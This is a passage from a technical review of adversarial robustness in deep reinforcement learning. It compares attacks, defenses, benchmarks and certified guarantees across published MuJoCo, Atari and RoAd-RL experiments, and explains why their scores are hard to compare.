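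The comparison includes no vanilla agent, so the next table measures the loss of nominal return from the best undisturbed agent on each task.

| Agent | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL + SA | −19% | −11% | −25% |
| RADIAL + SA | −11% | −19% | −28% |
| RaC-Mono | −10% | −22% | −31% |
| RaC-Radial | 0% | −26% | −13% |
| RaC-SA | −16% | −36% | −10% |

These losses may be underestimated for HalfCheetah. The 2021 vanilla agent earned 7,117 points, 21% more than RaC-Radial's 5,903, with the same network size and number of training steps.

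Surprisingly, Robust Sarsa, the oldest of the three attacks, reduced return the most for 13 of the 24 agents, compared with 8 for SA-RL and 3 for PA-AD. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, PA-AD had been the most damaging attack on 11 of 12 defended agents. Perfectly trained SA-RL or PA-AD attackers would always do at least as much damage as Robust Sarsa, so the attackers trained in 2026 missed weaknesses in at least those 13 agents, despite the size of the sweep.

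### Reasons to discount the rankings

The RaC researchers trained the agents for all the competing methods, and how they selected agents could have affected the results. For each method, they first picked the agents with the highest nominal return. They then discarded those that did badly against 40 Robust Sarsa attackers, ran the full sweep on the rest and reported the agent that did best under attack. A weaker penalty often gives a higher nominal return, so the first step may have removed the most robust SA agents before they were attacked. The SA agent they report for Walker2d had a 37% higher return without attack than the 2021 SA-PPO agent.

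RaC also had more chances to do well because it was tuned over more settings. If the learning rates of the policy and value networks varied independently, the grid for SA had 72 settings, while RaC-SA had at least 144 for each of three values of the tolerance η. The main results use the best tolerance for each task. With η fixed at 20%, RaC-SA's return on HalfCheetah under the Robust Sarsa attack falls from 4,802 to 4,435, below the 4,614 of RADIAL with SA.

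The training schedules also differed. The fixed-weight methods raised the perturbation budget gradually and reached its full size only after 75% of training, while the RaC methods used the full budget throughout. Some of RaC's advantage may come from training longer at the full budget rather than from learning the weight.

Nor did the agents respect their tolerances. Five of the six RaC-SA and RaC-Radial agents lost a larger share of their return than η allowed. RaC-Radial on Hopper, for example, had a tolerance of 20% and lost 43%. (The constraint applies to discounted return and the table reports undiscounted return, so the two shares need not match exactly, but a gap this large suggests that the constraint works only as a rough guide.)

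The interquartile mean probably exaggerates the gap between strong and weak agents. On Walker2d, the standard deviation between episodes exceeds 1,000 points in 16 of the 24 attacked results. Under Robust Sarsa, WocaR-RL has an interquartile mean of 185 points and a standard deviation of 1,907. If a fifth of its episodes earned 5,000 points and the rest earned 185, the interquartile mean would be 185, the standard deviation about 1,930 and the ordinary mean about 1,150.

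It may also overstate the performance of RaC-Radial, which earned 4,849 under Robust Sarsa with a standard deviation of 2,002. The agent earns only about 5,600 without an attack, so most of that spread must come from bad episodes. WocaR-RL with SA earned 4,444 under the same attack with a standard deviation of 842, so it could well rank above RaC-Radial on Walker2d if the two were compared by their ordinary means.

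### Which gains vanished, shrank or held

A later paper can report a lower score because it used a stronger attack or because it tested a different agent. The drops in 2021 came from stronger attacks, since the agents were the same. The comparison with 2026 is less direct because the agents were retrained. The next table compares the lowest published return of each earlier agent with that of its retrained counterpart, at the same budget.

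| Method and task | Earlier agent | Agent retrained in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SA, HalfCheetah | 2,512 | 3,796 |
| SA, Hopper | 856 | 1,129 |
| SA, Walker2d | 1,042 | 401 |
| WocaR-RL with SA penalty, HalfCheetah | 4,269 | 4,397 |

SA's scores rose on two tasks and fell on one. A larger set of attackers can't make an unchanged agent look more robust, so the gains must come from retraining, selection, the averaging method or weaker attackers. These factors can change a method's score by more than 1,000 points, so a lead of a few hundred points between papers means little. On Walker2d, PA-AD had already cut the old SA-PPO agent's score from 2,908 to 1,042, so a better attack explains most of the fall from the original score. The remaining 641 points are more likely due to retraining and selection, because the new agent had a much higher nominal return and apparently a less cautious policy.

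The most dramatic result, WocaR-RL's fall from 5,666 points to −89, is weak evidence about the method Liang and colleagues published, because the retrained version lacked the original's SA penalty and memory. With the penalty restored, it kept 4,397 points, about the same as the original. The re-evaluation does contradict their report that WocaR-PPO stayed strong on Hopper without the penalty, since the retrained agent earned only 596 points there. The missing memory could explain some of that difference.

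RADIAL may have done poorly on Walker2d because it had too little training. Andam and colleagues trained it for 2 million steps. Its nominal return there had more than halved when Liang and colleagues cut training from 4 million steps to 2 million.

Stronger attacks eliminated the protection that naive adversarial training seemed to give, and most of the protection that SA gives on Walker2d when it is the only defense. ATLA's gains shrank under PA-AD but remained substantial on HalfCheetah and Ant. Those gains also depend on the training run. Under the SA-RL attack on HalfCheetah, the 2021 ATLA agent scored 5,058 points, but the one that Andam and colleagues trained in 2026 scored only 343.

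Agents that combine SA with WocaR-RL or RADIAL held up best. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, they kept 87% to 93% of their nominal return under every attack tried. SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN also kept most of their points on Pong. But the 2026 sweep did not include Ant, Atari, ATLA or PA-ATLA, so nobody has tested those results with as many attackers.

Results on Hopper have improved least. The best agent of 2026 kept 1,487 points under attack, about the same as the 1,529 that PA-ATLA kept in 2021, and it gave up more nominal return. A fall ends the episode in Hopper, so a few well-timed false observations can make the agent fall and lose all later reward. Perhaps no policy can do much better at this attack budget, but the highest achievable worst-case return on Hopper is unknown.

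## Why published robustness scores are hard to compare

PA-ATLA's 1,529 points on Hopper in 2021 and RaC-Radial's 1,487 in 2026 are hard to compare, even though these two papers have more in common than most pairs. Both agents faced an attack budget of 0.075, but the researchers trained different numbers of attackers, averaged the episodes differently and used different rules to choose which agent to report.

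### Settings of the main experiments

The table gives the settings used for several of the scores quoted so far and in *RoAd-RL*. Budgets appear in the same order as tasks.

| Experiments | Tasks | Budget ε and norm | Attacks | Episodes per score | Agent reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO, 2020 | Hopper, Walker2d, Humanoid | 0.075, 0.05, 0.075 (ℓ∞) | 5 attacks | 50 | One per method |
| SA-DDPG, 2020 | Ant, Hopper, Walker2d, InvertedPendulum, Reacher | 0.2, 0.075, 0.05, 0.3, 1.5 (ℓ∞) | 5 attacks | 50 | Median of 11 |
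| SA-DQN, 2020 | Four Atari games | 1/255 (ℓ∞) | PGD, 10 steps | 50 | One per method |
| ATLA, 2021 | Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant | 0.075, 0.05, 0.15, 0.15 (ℓ∞) | 6 attacks, 130 to 230 trained attackers | 50 | Median of 21 |
| Andam and colleagues, 2026 | Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah | 0.075, 0.05, 0.15 (ℓ∞) | 3 attacks, 2,328 trained attackers | 1,000 | Best under attack |
| *RoAd-RL*, 2026 | LunarLander, Highway | 0 to 0.05 (ℓ∞ or ℓ2) | 3 gradient attacks, PGD with 10 steps | 600 (120 at each of 5 budgets) | One per task and algorithm |

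Comparing SA-DDPG and SA-PPO directly on Ant is misleading because only SA-PPO faced a learned adversary. SA-DDPG kept 1,820 of its 2,254 points (81%) at an attack budget of 0.2, while SA-PPO kept 2,511 of 4,292 (59%) at a smaller budget of 0.15. Under the older attacks, SA-PPO's lowest return was 3,412 (79%), so nearly all of the apparent difference in robustness comes from the difference in attacks.

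On Atari, the budget tripled from 1/255 in 2020 to 3/255 in the 2022 experiments of Liang and colleagues. SA-DQN's lowest score on BankHeist fell from 1,232 to 489 between the two sets of experiments. The larger budget probably explains little of this drop, because the agent still scored 1,176 under the PGD attack at 3/255. The rest came from PA-AD, an attack that nobody had run on the 2020 agent.

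Attacks can differ even within one table. Zhang and colleagues compared SA-DQN with an older method, robust imitation learning, using scores copied from that method's original paper. Those scores came from a 4-step PGD attack, while SA-DQN was tested against a 10-step one. SA-DQN scored higher on Pong, BankHeist and RoadRunner against what was probably the stronger attack, so the mismatch doesn't undermine its advantage there. On Freeway the older method scored higher, 32.5 to 30.0, but a 10-step attack might erase that lead.

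Tasks with the same name can also differ. The 2020 DDPG experiments used version 2 of Ant, which gives the agent 111 readings. Version 4 leaves out the contact forces by default and gives the agent 27, so the attacker has far fewer numbers to falsify. The Atari agents from 2020 saw one frame at a time, while many other DQN agents see the last four.

Agents with similar returns are hard to rank when each is tested on few episodes. The 2021 paper reports a nominal return for the final HalfCheetah agent (ATLA with LSTM and SA penalty) of 6,157 in one table and 6,300 in another. With 50 episodes and a standard deviation of 852, the standard error is about 120 points, so this gap of 143 is unsurprising. With 1,000 episodes, the standard error would be about 27.

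### What epsilon means after normalization

Pixels have a fixed scale, so 1/255 is the same change for every Atari agent. MuJoCo readings are angles, speeds and forces in different units, and PPO agents usually normalize them before the network sees them. The program keeps a running mean mᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ for each reading i and passes on

(sᵢ − mᵢ) / σᵢ.

An attacker who may change the normalized reading by ε can therefore change the physical reading by

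ε · σᵢ.

The attack budget ε limits how far an attacker can shift each reading, measured in standard deviations, and it is 0.075 on Hopper and 1.5 on Reacher. If the readings follow a bell curve, a shift of 1.5 standard deviations is enough to make an average reading look like one from the top 7%.

Suppose a robot's knee angle readings have a standard deviation of 0.2 radians and its knee speed readings have one of 4 radians per second. At ε = 0.075, the attacker can falsify the angle by 0.015 radians, a little less than one degree, and the speed by 0.3 radians per second. A real sensor with a fixed error of 0.05 in both units would be a quite different threat, corresponding to ε = 0.25 for the angle and ε = 0.0125 for the speed.

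The standard deviations come from the agent's own training data, so they also depend on how it moves. Suppose a second agent has a calmer gait, with the same spread of angles but a standard deviation of only 2 for the speed. At the same ε, its attacker can falsify the speed by only 0.15. If both agents fall whenever the speed reading is wrong by more than 0.2, the attack makes only the first agent fall. A table of scores would then show the second as more robust, even though both tolerate the same physical error.

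Raising ε to 0.15 for the calmer agent would give both agents the same speed budget but double its angle budget. No single ε makes the two tests equal, because the ratio between the agents' spreads is different for speed than for angle.

This could matter for robust training, since smoother policies may visit a narrower range of states. Training under attack could also widen the range of readings, if it makes the agent stumble more often. Researchers could settle the question by publishing the standard deviations next to the returns.

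Another remedy is to set every agent's budget using the same standard deviations. For DDPG, Zhang and colleagues used those of an unattacked vanilla agent. That makes their DDPG agents comparable with each other but not with PPO agents. If a reading varies a third more in a PPO agent's training data than in the vanilla DDPG data, a budget of 0.15 for the PPO agent allows the same physical error as 0.2 for the DDPG agent. The two Ant budgets may therefore allow more similar errors than they appear to, or the smaller budget may even allow the larger error.

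### Budgets with no common scale

The meaning of ε also depends on the norm. An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each reading, while an ℓ2 budget limits the length of the whole perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes. With 8 readings and ε = 0.05, an ℓ∞ attacker can change every reading by 0.05, for a total length of 0.14. An ℓ2 attacker who spreads the change evenly can change each reading by only 0.018.

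For the same ε, the longest perturbation allowed under an ℓ∞ limit is √n times as long as the longest allowed under an ℓ2 limit, where n is the number of values in the observation. A stack of four Atari frames has 28,224 pixel values, so the ratio is 168.

Budgets for different targets are even harder to convert. Suppose a policy changes its motor command by 4 units for every unit of change in a reading. An error of 0.05 in the reading then shifts the command by 0.2, so for this policy an observation budget of 0.05 has the same effect as an action budget of 0.2. For a smoother policy that changes its command by only 1 unit, the equivalent action budget is 0.05. SA training aims to lower this ratio of command change to reading change, so the conversion rate depends on the defense being tested.

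Budgets for perturbed dynamics are expressed in still other units, for example as ranges of mass and friction. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) lists the ranges for several MuJoCo tasks.

| Task and parameter | Reference value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, torso mass | 0.33 | 0.1 to 3.0 |
| Ant, front left leg mass | 0.04 | 0.01 to 3.0 |
| HalfCheetah, torso mass | 6.36 | 0.1 to 7.0 |
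| Hopper, torso mass | 3.53 | 0.1 to 3.0 |

Ant's torso can be up to nine times its normal mass and its leg up to 75 times, while HalfCheetah's torso can gain only 10% but lose more than 98%. Hopper's normal mass lies outside the range given for it. Unless that is a misprint, the range excludes the normal robot, and a policy's "worst-case" return could be higher than its return on the normal robot.

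These changes also last for a whole episode, whereas an attacker who alters observations picks a new error at every step. An observation error of 0.05 standard deviations can't be converted into kilograms of torso mass. Testers could instead choose budgets that do equal harm, such as those that each halve a vanilla agent's return, but those budgets would be equal only for that agent.

### Two benchmarks for robustness in general

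Since no conversion exists, researchers have tried to agree on shared tests. The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (*RRLS*; Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) offers six MuJoCo control tasks with two types of uncertainty set. An uncertainty set is a collection of environments, such as those in the mass ranges above, and a policy's score is its performance in the environment where it does worst. Groups that use the same task and set are at least trying to estimate the same worst-case performance.

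The suite also includes wrappers, code that modifies an environment. They can randomize the environment's parameters, corrupt actions with some probability or let an adversary change the dynamics. But the suite focuses on the environment, so it sets no standard for the false observations that SA-PPO, ATLA and RaC defend against.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a much broader benchmark, with more than sixty tasks involving walking robots, robot hands, groups of cooperating agents and others. Modules called disruptors can alter the observed state, the observed reward, the action or the environment, at every step or at longer intervals. The changes can be random, adversarial, or shifts in the robot's own body or surroundings. Not every task supports every disruptor.

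This range lets researchers test one agent against many kinds of disturbance. Gu and colleagues report that existing algorithms often do worse than expected on hard tasks, even when only one part of the process is disturbed. However, any algorithm can serve as the adversary, so scores from two papers that use the benchmark can be hard to compare because the attackers may differ greatly in strength. One adversary that Gu and colleagues supply is a large language model, which receives a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and writes a false state. Unlike a learned adversary, it doesn't improve by practicing on the victim.

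The benchmark offers Gaussian noise as a default disturbance. This noise has no upper limit, so its standard deviation doesn't cap the size of a disturbance the way ε does. Perturbed rewards affect an agent only during training, because a finished policy acts on observations and doesn't use the reward.

Few researchers have adopted either benchmark so far. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, calls both promising but less mature than the established robustness libraries for other kinds of machine learning. For false observations, the closest thing to a standard is the habit of reusing settings from earlier work. Andam and colleagues, for example, kept the old MuJoCo budgets so that readers could compare their results with earlier ones.

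### RoAd-RL and the harm done by filters

*RoAd-RL*, which Mohan, Kriegl and Schön released in June 2026, focuses on false observations. They trained agents with DQN, PPO and SAC (soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous actions) to land a simulated spacecraft in LunarLander and to drive in Highway. They tested these six agents under every combination of four attack settings, including no attack, and eight defense settings, including no defense, for a total of 192 configurations and 115,200 test episodes.

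All the defenses in the benchmark are filters that process the observation before the policy sees it, and none of the agents was trained for robustness. The attacks are FGSM (the one-step fast gradient sign method), PGD, and JSMA, which changes only the two most influential readings at each iteration. The benchmark includes no learned adversary, so its scores are not comparable with those of SA-PPO or ATLA.

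Each score summarizes an agent's return at five budgets, ε, from 0 to 0.05. It is the area under the curve of return against ε, divided by the same area for the undisturbed agent, so a score of 1 means no loss of return. The table shows a selection of the scores.

| Agent and attack | No filter | Detector | Outlier clipping | Smoothing | Median | Added noise | Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
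| LunarLander DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | −2.018 | −0.453 | 0.805 | 0.794 | 0.728 | 0.547 |
| LunarLander SAC, PGD | 0.590 | −0.634 | −0.846 | 0.752 | 0.656 | 0.556 | 0.346 |
| Highway DQN, FGSM | 0.969 | 0.979 | 0.983 | 0.964 | 0.953 | 0.965 | 0.933 |
| Highway SAC, PGD | 1.004 | 0.170 | 0.302 | 0.530 | 0.546 | 1.003 | 0.979 |

Smoothing, which averages the last three observations, recovered about 40% of what the LunarLander SAC agent had lost to PGD. On Highway, the attacks did not harm the SAC agent, but smoothing cut its score almost in half, probably because averaging adds a delay. The Highway result contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that smoothing "consistently achieves strong performance".

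On LunarLander, and for the SAC agent on Highway, outlier clipping and the detector did far more damage than the attacks. With the detector, the LunarLander DQN agent scored −2.018, −2.019 and −2.027 under the three attacks. These similar scores suggest that the detector itself caused nearly all of the loss. A score of −2.02 corresponds to roughly −550 points if the undisturbed agent earned about 273, its best average in training.

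The design of these filters suggests how they fail. When the detector flags an observation, it substitutes the last one it considered clean. If it flags a fast descent, the agent steers by outdated readings of its position. Outlier clipping moves any value far from the recent median closer to it. Two of the lander's eight readings record whether a leg is touching the ground, and both stay at 0 until touchdown, so the filter might erase the signal that the craft has landed. Neither explanation is backed by an experiment.

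The rounding filter keeps 4 bits per reading, or 16 levels. If a reading ranges from −1 to 1, rounding can shift it by up to 0.067, which is more than the largest attack budget in the benchmark.

The results table omits all results for one filter and the other filtered agents' scores without an attack, so it covers only 126 of the 192 configurations. The unattacked scores would directly show how much each filter reduces nominal return.

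### Scores that RoAd-RL's attacks can and cannot support

The attacks in *RoAd-RL* don't appear to be adaptive. According to the library's developers, an attack receives the observation, the policy, the budget, the step number and a random seed, but not the filter or the past observations that the filter has stored. The attack therefore targets the policy alone, and the filter then processes the result.

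This casts much more doubt on the good scores than on the bad ones. An attacker who knew about the detector could only do more harm, so the detector would still fail on LunarLander. Smoothing's score of 0.752 might fall if the attacker knew about the smoothing and used a constant error, which averaging doesn't reduce.

The PGD attack may also be weak for a reason unrelated to filters. Each of its ten steps moves a reading by a tenth of ε, so the reading changes by the full ε allowed only if every step goes in the same direction. With seven steps up and three down, it changes by only 0.4ε. FGSM moves every reading by the full ε in one step. That could be why FGSM did more damage than PGD to the unfiltered DQN agent on LunarLander (0.793 under FGSM, 0.848 under PGD), although an attack with more steps should normally do better. Rerunning PGD with larger steps, and clipping the total change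 to ε, would test this explanation.

Algorithms are also hard to compare with each other because the library uses ℓ∞ budgets for agents with discrete actions and ℓ2 budgets for those with continuous actions. On LunarLander, at the same ε, an attacker can make a perturbation almost three times as long against the DQN agent as against the SAC agent.

Some scores reflect the agent or the formula more than robustness. The Highway PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 in all 21 published combinations, including those with the filters that ruined SAC. It may ignore its observations, which a test with a frozen observation would reveal. On LunarLander, the PPO agent scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack without a filter, and as low as −16.7 with outlier clipping. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön warn that this agent was weak to begin with and that its high scores don't show robustness.

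Dividing by a small nominal return also exaggerates changes. An agent whose return drops from 20 points to −320 scores −16, while one that drops from 270 to −70 loses the same 340 points but scores about −0.26.

Averaging over budgets can also hide a collapse. Suppose an agent keeps its full return up to ε = 0.025 but earns nothing at 0.05. With linear interpolation between the tested budgets, it scores 0.75, almost the same as the 0.76 scored by an agent that loses a quarter of its return at every budget above zero. A plot of return against budget would show the difference.

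The library's design allows better attacks. A tester could package the smoothing filter and the network as a single policy, and the existing gradient attacks would then differentiate through both. Rounding would need a substitute gradient, since its true gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attack on a detector would also have to track the observations in the detector's buffer.

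## Guaranteed returns and measured worst cases

All the scores compared so far are returns measured under attack, and a better attack could lower any of them. A certificate rules this out, but researchers use "certificate" for guarantees of very different strength. Only the last row of this table describes a certified return.

| Guarantee | Method | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's action won't change | Action certification | Per step |
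| The network's estimate for the chosen action won't fall below a computed value | CARRL | Per step |
| The average return won't fall below a computed value | Policy smoothing | Whole episode |

### A perfect score without one certified action

Zhang and colleagues certified the actions of their DQN agents in 2020. At each frame they used convex relaxation to compute an upper bound on

Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)

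over all false observations ŝ in B(s), where a* is again the agent's action at the true state and a is any other action. If the bound is below 0 for every a, no permitted perturbation can change the action. The action certification rate is the share of actions in the test episodes that pass this check.

The table compares the two versions of SA-DQN at ε = 1/255.

| Game | Gradient search: return under PGD | Gradient search: certified actions | Convex relaxation: return under PGD | Convex relaxation: certified actions |
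|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 0% | 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 23.7 | 0% | 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,006 | 0% | 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 20,402 | 0% | 44,732 | 47.5% |

On Pong, agents with a certification rate of 0% got both the best and the worst possible scores under attack. None of the actions of the agent trained with gradient search could be certified, yet it won every game 21 to 0. The vanilla DQN, also at 0%, lost every game 21 to 0.

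One explanation for the perfect score is that the agent is robust and the relaxation is too loose to prove it. Bounds that ignore how the values of a and a* rise and fall together can allow for a overtaking a* even if it never does. Training with convex relaxation directly reduces such bounds, so it produces networks that are easy to certify. Training with gradient search doesn't optimize for tight bounds, even if it makes the network robust.

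The other explanation is that PGD missed a weakness. Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack on the agents trained with convex relaxation, using 50 steps instead of 10, and the agents' scores didn't drop. They report only the 10-step attack for the agents trained with gradient search. Running an exact verifier on a sample of frames could show which explanation is right, because it finds the true maximum instead of a bound.

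### From certified actions to a certified return

Certifying every action in Pong also certified the return, but only for the 50 test episodes. If those episodes are a random sample, then with 95% confidence, at least 94% of all episodes would have every action certified.

A rate slightly below 100% is much less useful than one of 100%. If n decisions are uncertified and an attacker can choose among m actions at each, finding the worst return takes up to mⁿ simulated episodes. (The paper prints nᵐ, apparently with the letters swapped.) In an episode of 1,000 decisions with two possible actions at each, BankHeist's rate leaves 16 decisions uncertified, so a tester has to simulate 65,536 episodes. RoadRunner's rate leaves 525 uncertified, and the number is about 10¹⁵⁸. These counts may be too low, because a changed action leads to new states whose actions also need certifying.

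With continuous actions, almost any perturbation changes the action slightly, so Zhang and colleagues instead compute an upper bound on how much it changes. This bound was a few times smaller for SA-DDPG than for the other DDPG agents on all five tasks. But how much a small change in action affects the return depends on the body the agent controls. Suppose action errors add 0.01 units to a robot's imbalance at every step. The imbalance never exceeds 0.1 units if the robot's own dynamics shrink it by 10% per step, but it reaches 11.6 units after 50 steps if they increase it by 10% per step.

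### Choosing the action with the best guaranteed value

An agent can also use certified bounds to choose its actions. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) leaves a trained DQN unchanged and replaces the rule that picks the action. The method, CARRL, assumes that the true state lies within ε of what the agent observes.

1. For each action, it computes a lower bound on the network's value estimate over all the states that the observation could stand for.
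2. It takes the action with the highest lower bound.

Suppose a robot sees a pedestrian slightly to one side of its path. Going straight has an estimated value of 0.9, but the value could be as low as −0.2 if the pedestrian is a little closer than observed. Turning away has an estimated value of 0.8 and is worth at least 0.6 under the same error. An ordinary DQN goes straight because that action has the higher estimate, while CARRL turns away because that action has the better worst case.

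The bound comes from replacing each unit of the network with straight lines. A ReLU unit outputs its input z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If z can lie anywhere between −1 and 3, the output always lies between 0.75z and 0.75(z + 1). Combining such lines through all layers gives a linear function w · s + b that never exceeds the network's value estimate. Its minimum over a box around the observation s_obs is

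w · s_obs + b − Σᵢ εᵢ|wᵢ|.

Each reading i has its own budget εᵢ, so engineers can specify the position budget in meters and set the budget for an exactly known reading to zero. A single ε for normalized readings, by contrast, means different physical errors for different agents. The computation is also fast. One pass through the network with bounds took about 2 milliseconds, compared with 1 for an ordinary pass, and choosing among 11 actions took about 20.

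However, the guarantee applies to the network's estimate, not to the return the agent will earn. Lütjens and colleagues assume that training has found the true optimal values. Even those values leave out the effect of a continuing attack, because they describe an agent that sees correctly from the next step on. The action with the highest lower bound also may not have the best worst case. If one action is worth at least 5 but has a computed bound of 3, and another is worth at least 4 and has a bound of 3.5, CARRL will choose the second.

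### CARRL outside its own guarantee

Lütjens and colleagues tested CARRL in a simulation where a robot has to reach a goal without hitting another moving agent. The attacker falsified the other agent's position. A larger ε led to fewer collisions, and with no attack it lowered the reward only marginally. But once ε exceeded about 0.1, the reward fell sharply because the robot ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal. Lütjens and colleagues attribute this behavior to inaccurate value estimates for states far from the training data.

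The strongest attack moved the observed position by 0.23 meters. An agent that assumes an error of at most 0.1 has no guarantee against this attack, because the true position is outside the range it considers. The same problem occurs on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole and can earn up to 200 points. Random noise of up to 0.25 on every reading reduced an ordinary DQN's score from 199 points to 141, while CARRL with ε = 0.05 earned 180. Because the noise is uniform and affects four readings, all four errors stay within 0.05 on only about one step in 600. CARRL therefore helped because it chose actions cautiously, not because its guarantee applied.

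The attack was not adaptive either. The robot used CARRL's rule, but the attack searched for the false position that would make an ordinary DQN take its worst action. An attacker who knew the rule might instead make the other agent appear to block every route, so that the robot stops or turns back.

### The bound behind the SA penalty

The theorem that motivates the SA penalty does bound the return itself. It limits the loss to α · D, where D is the largest total variation distance that a permitted false observation can cause. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues gave the constant as

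α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R,

where R is the largest absolute value of any reward. At γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times R. But discounted returns always lie between −100R and 100R, so no attacker can remove more than 200R. The theorem therefore gives new information only when D is below about 1%, or 0.5% if rewards are never negative. For a PPO policy with a single action coordinate, D reaches 1% as soon as a false observation shifts the intended action by 2.5% of the policy's own random spread.

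In 2026, Andam and colleagues corrected the constant to 2R/(1 − γ)², which is 20,000R at γ = 0.99. The original proof left out a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in one of its two terms. The correction changes the constant by only 1% at this γ, but the old inequality fails in a small example.

A car earns 1 point per step on the road. If it enters a ditch, it loses 1 point per step forever. The car always drives straight when it sees the road and swerves with probability D when it sees the ditch. If an adversary shows it the ditch at every step, the car leaves the road with probability D per step. The table gives the loss of discounted return for a car that starts on the road.

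| D | Actual loss | 2020 bound | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.1998 | 0.1980 | 0.2000 |
| 0.001 | 18.2 | 19.8 | 20.0 |
| 0.01 | 100.5 | 198.0 | 200.0 |

In the first row, the actual loss exceeds the 2020 bound. The corrected bound holds, and it is almost exact for small D.

This also explains why the bound is so loose on ordinary tasks. Suppose the car loses 1 point when it swerves and is back on the road at the next step. With D = 0.001, the attacker now removes only 0.1 points in total, but the corrected bound is still 20. Its formula contains only D, γ and R, so the bound must also hold for tasks in which one mistake ruins the rest of the episode. A tighter bound needs information about whether the agent can recover.

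### Certifying the whole episode

In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi certify the return without requiring individual actions to stay the same, since many wrong actions do little harm. Their agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before acting on it. The attacker can decide how much to perturb each observation, but the perturbations e₁, e₂, … must satisfy

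√(‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖² + …) ≤ B,

where ‖e‖ is the ℓ2 length of a perturbation and B is the budget for the whole episode. If the agent reaches some score with probability p when nobody attacks, then under every such attack it reaches that score with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28. If the budget equals the noise level, B/σ is 1, and the guaranteed probability is Φ(0.28), or about 0.61.

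| Success without attack | B = 0.5σ | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.54 |

The formula works because noise makes small perturbations hard to distinguish. A bell curve that the attacker shifts slightly still overlaps heavily with the original, so most noisy observations could have come from either. Researchers had already used this fact to certify image classifiers. But an agent's actions reveal something about the noise it drew, and an attacker can use this to choose the next perturbation. The noisy observations then no longer follow a single shifted bell curve, so the proof for image classifiers does not apply to agents.

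Kumar and colleagues prove that the same formula holds anyway. They first show that an attacker gains nothing by acting randomly. They then show that no adaptive attacker can push the probability lower than an attacker in the least favorable task could by spending the whole budget on one coordinate of the first observation. That task is a game with a single decision, which the agent wins if one noisy reading stays below a threshold. If the threshold is 1.28σ above the true reading, the agent wins 90% of the time. An attacker who raises the reading by σ cuts this to 61%, the value the formula gives. No better guarantee is possible from p, B and σ alone, although the true worst case on a game like Pong may be much milder.

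Many tasks have more than two possible scores, so the certificate applies the formula to each threshold. Suppose an agent scores 200 points in 90% of episodes, 100 in 9%, and 0 in 1%, for an average of 189. At B = σ, the agent still has at least a 0.91 probability of scoring 100 or more and at least a 0.61 probability of scoring 200, which guarantees an average of about 152. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes finding a lower bound on the average return directly by solving an optimization problem.

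### What the episode certificates showed

Kumar and colleagues tested smoothed agents on CartPole, Mountain Car, Freeway and a version of Pong that ends after one point. They compared certified returns with the returns of undefended agents under an attack with the same kind of budget. To save its budget, the attacker perturbed an observation only when the resulting action would lower the agent's estimated value by enough.

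On Pong and CartPole, the smoothed agents' certified returns were higher than the undefended agents' returns under attack. The smoothed agents lost far less to the attack than their certificates allowed, so their true worst case could lie anywhere in the wide range between their certified returns and their returns under attack.

Kumar and colleagues estimated the certificates from 10,000 episodes per agent, so the guarantees hold with only 95% confidence. The number of episodes also limits how large a budget they can certify. If an agent won all 10,000 episodes, we could be 95% confident that its success probability is at least 0.9997. Its guaranteed success probability under attack would fall below one half at B = 3.4σ. Winning all of a million episodes would raise that limit only to 4.5σ.

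The tasks were also short. One-point Pong usually takes about 100 steps, and Freeway stopped after 250. Kumar and colleagues report that the certificates don't scale with game length when the agent plays full Pong. A full game has at least 21 rounds, and the same B has to cover all of them. An attacker who divides B evenly over 21 rounds has only 22% of it for each, so the certificate protects against much weaker interference per round.

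### Two budgets that don't match

The budget B can't be compared directly with the ε used for SA-PPO and most other agents in the MuJoCo experiments. On Hopper, the attacker may change each of 11 normalized readings by 0.075 at every step. The ℓ2 length of that perturbation is 0.075 · √11 ≈ 0.25 for one step, and over 1,000 steps it is

0.075 · √(11 · 1,000) ≈ 7.9.

With a noise level of σ = 0.2, this is 39 times σ. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time without an attack would have a guaranteed success probability of almost zero. Even one step of the Hopper attack would lower the guarantee from 0.90 to 0.52, and four steps to 0.11.

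Atari budgets have the same problem. Changing each of 84 × 84 pixels by 1/255 in 100 successive frames gives a total length of 3.3, or 16 times a noise level of 0.2. (Kumar and colleagues let the attacker alter each frame only once, when it first appears, so the frames that the agent remembers don't count again.)

An attacker with a whole-episode budget of B = 0.2 on Hopper can change each reading by only 0.0019 if it spreads the budget evenly. But it can also use the whole budget to change a single reading by 0.2 at a decisive moment, which is more than the usual Hopper budget allows. Each budget therefore allows changes that the other doesn't. Even on the same task, the difference between SA-PPO's attacked return and a smoothed agent's certified return would not measure how loose the certificate is, because the agents and threat models also differ.

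### The return lost to smoothing noise

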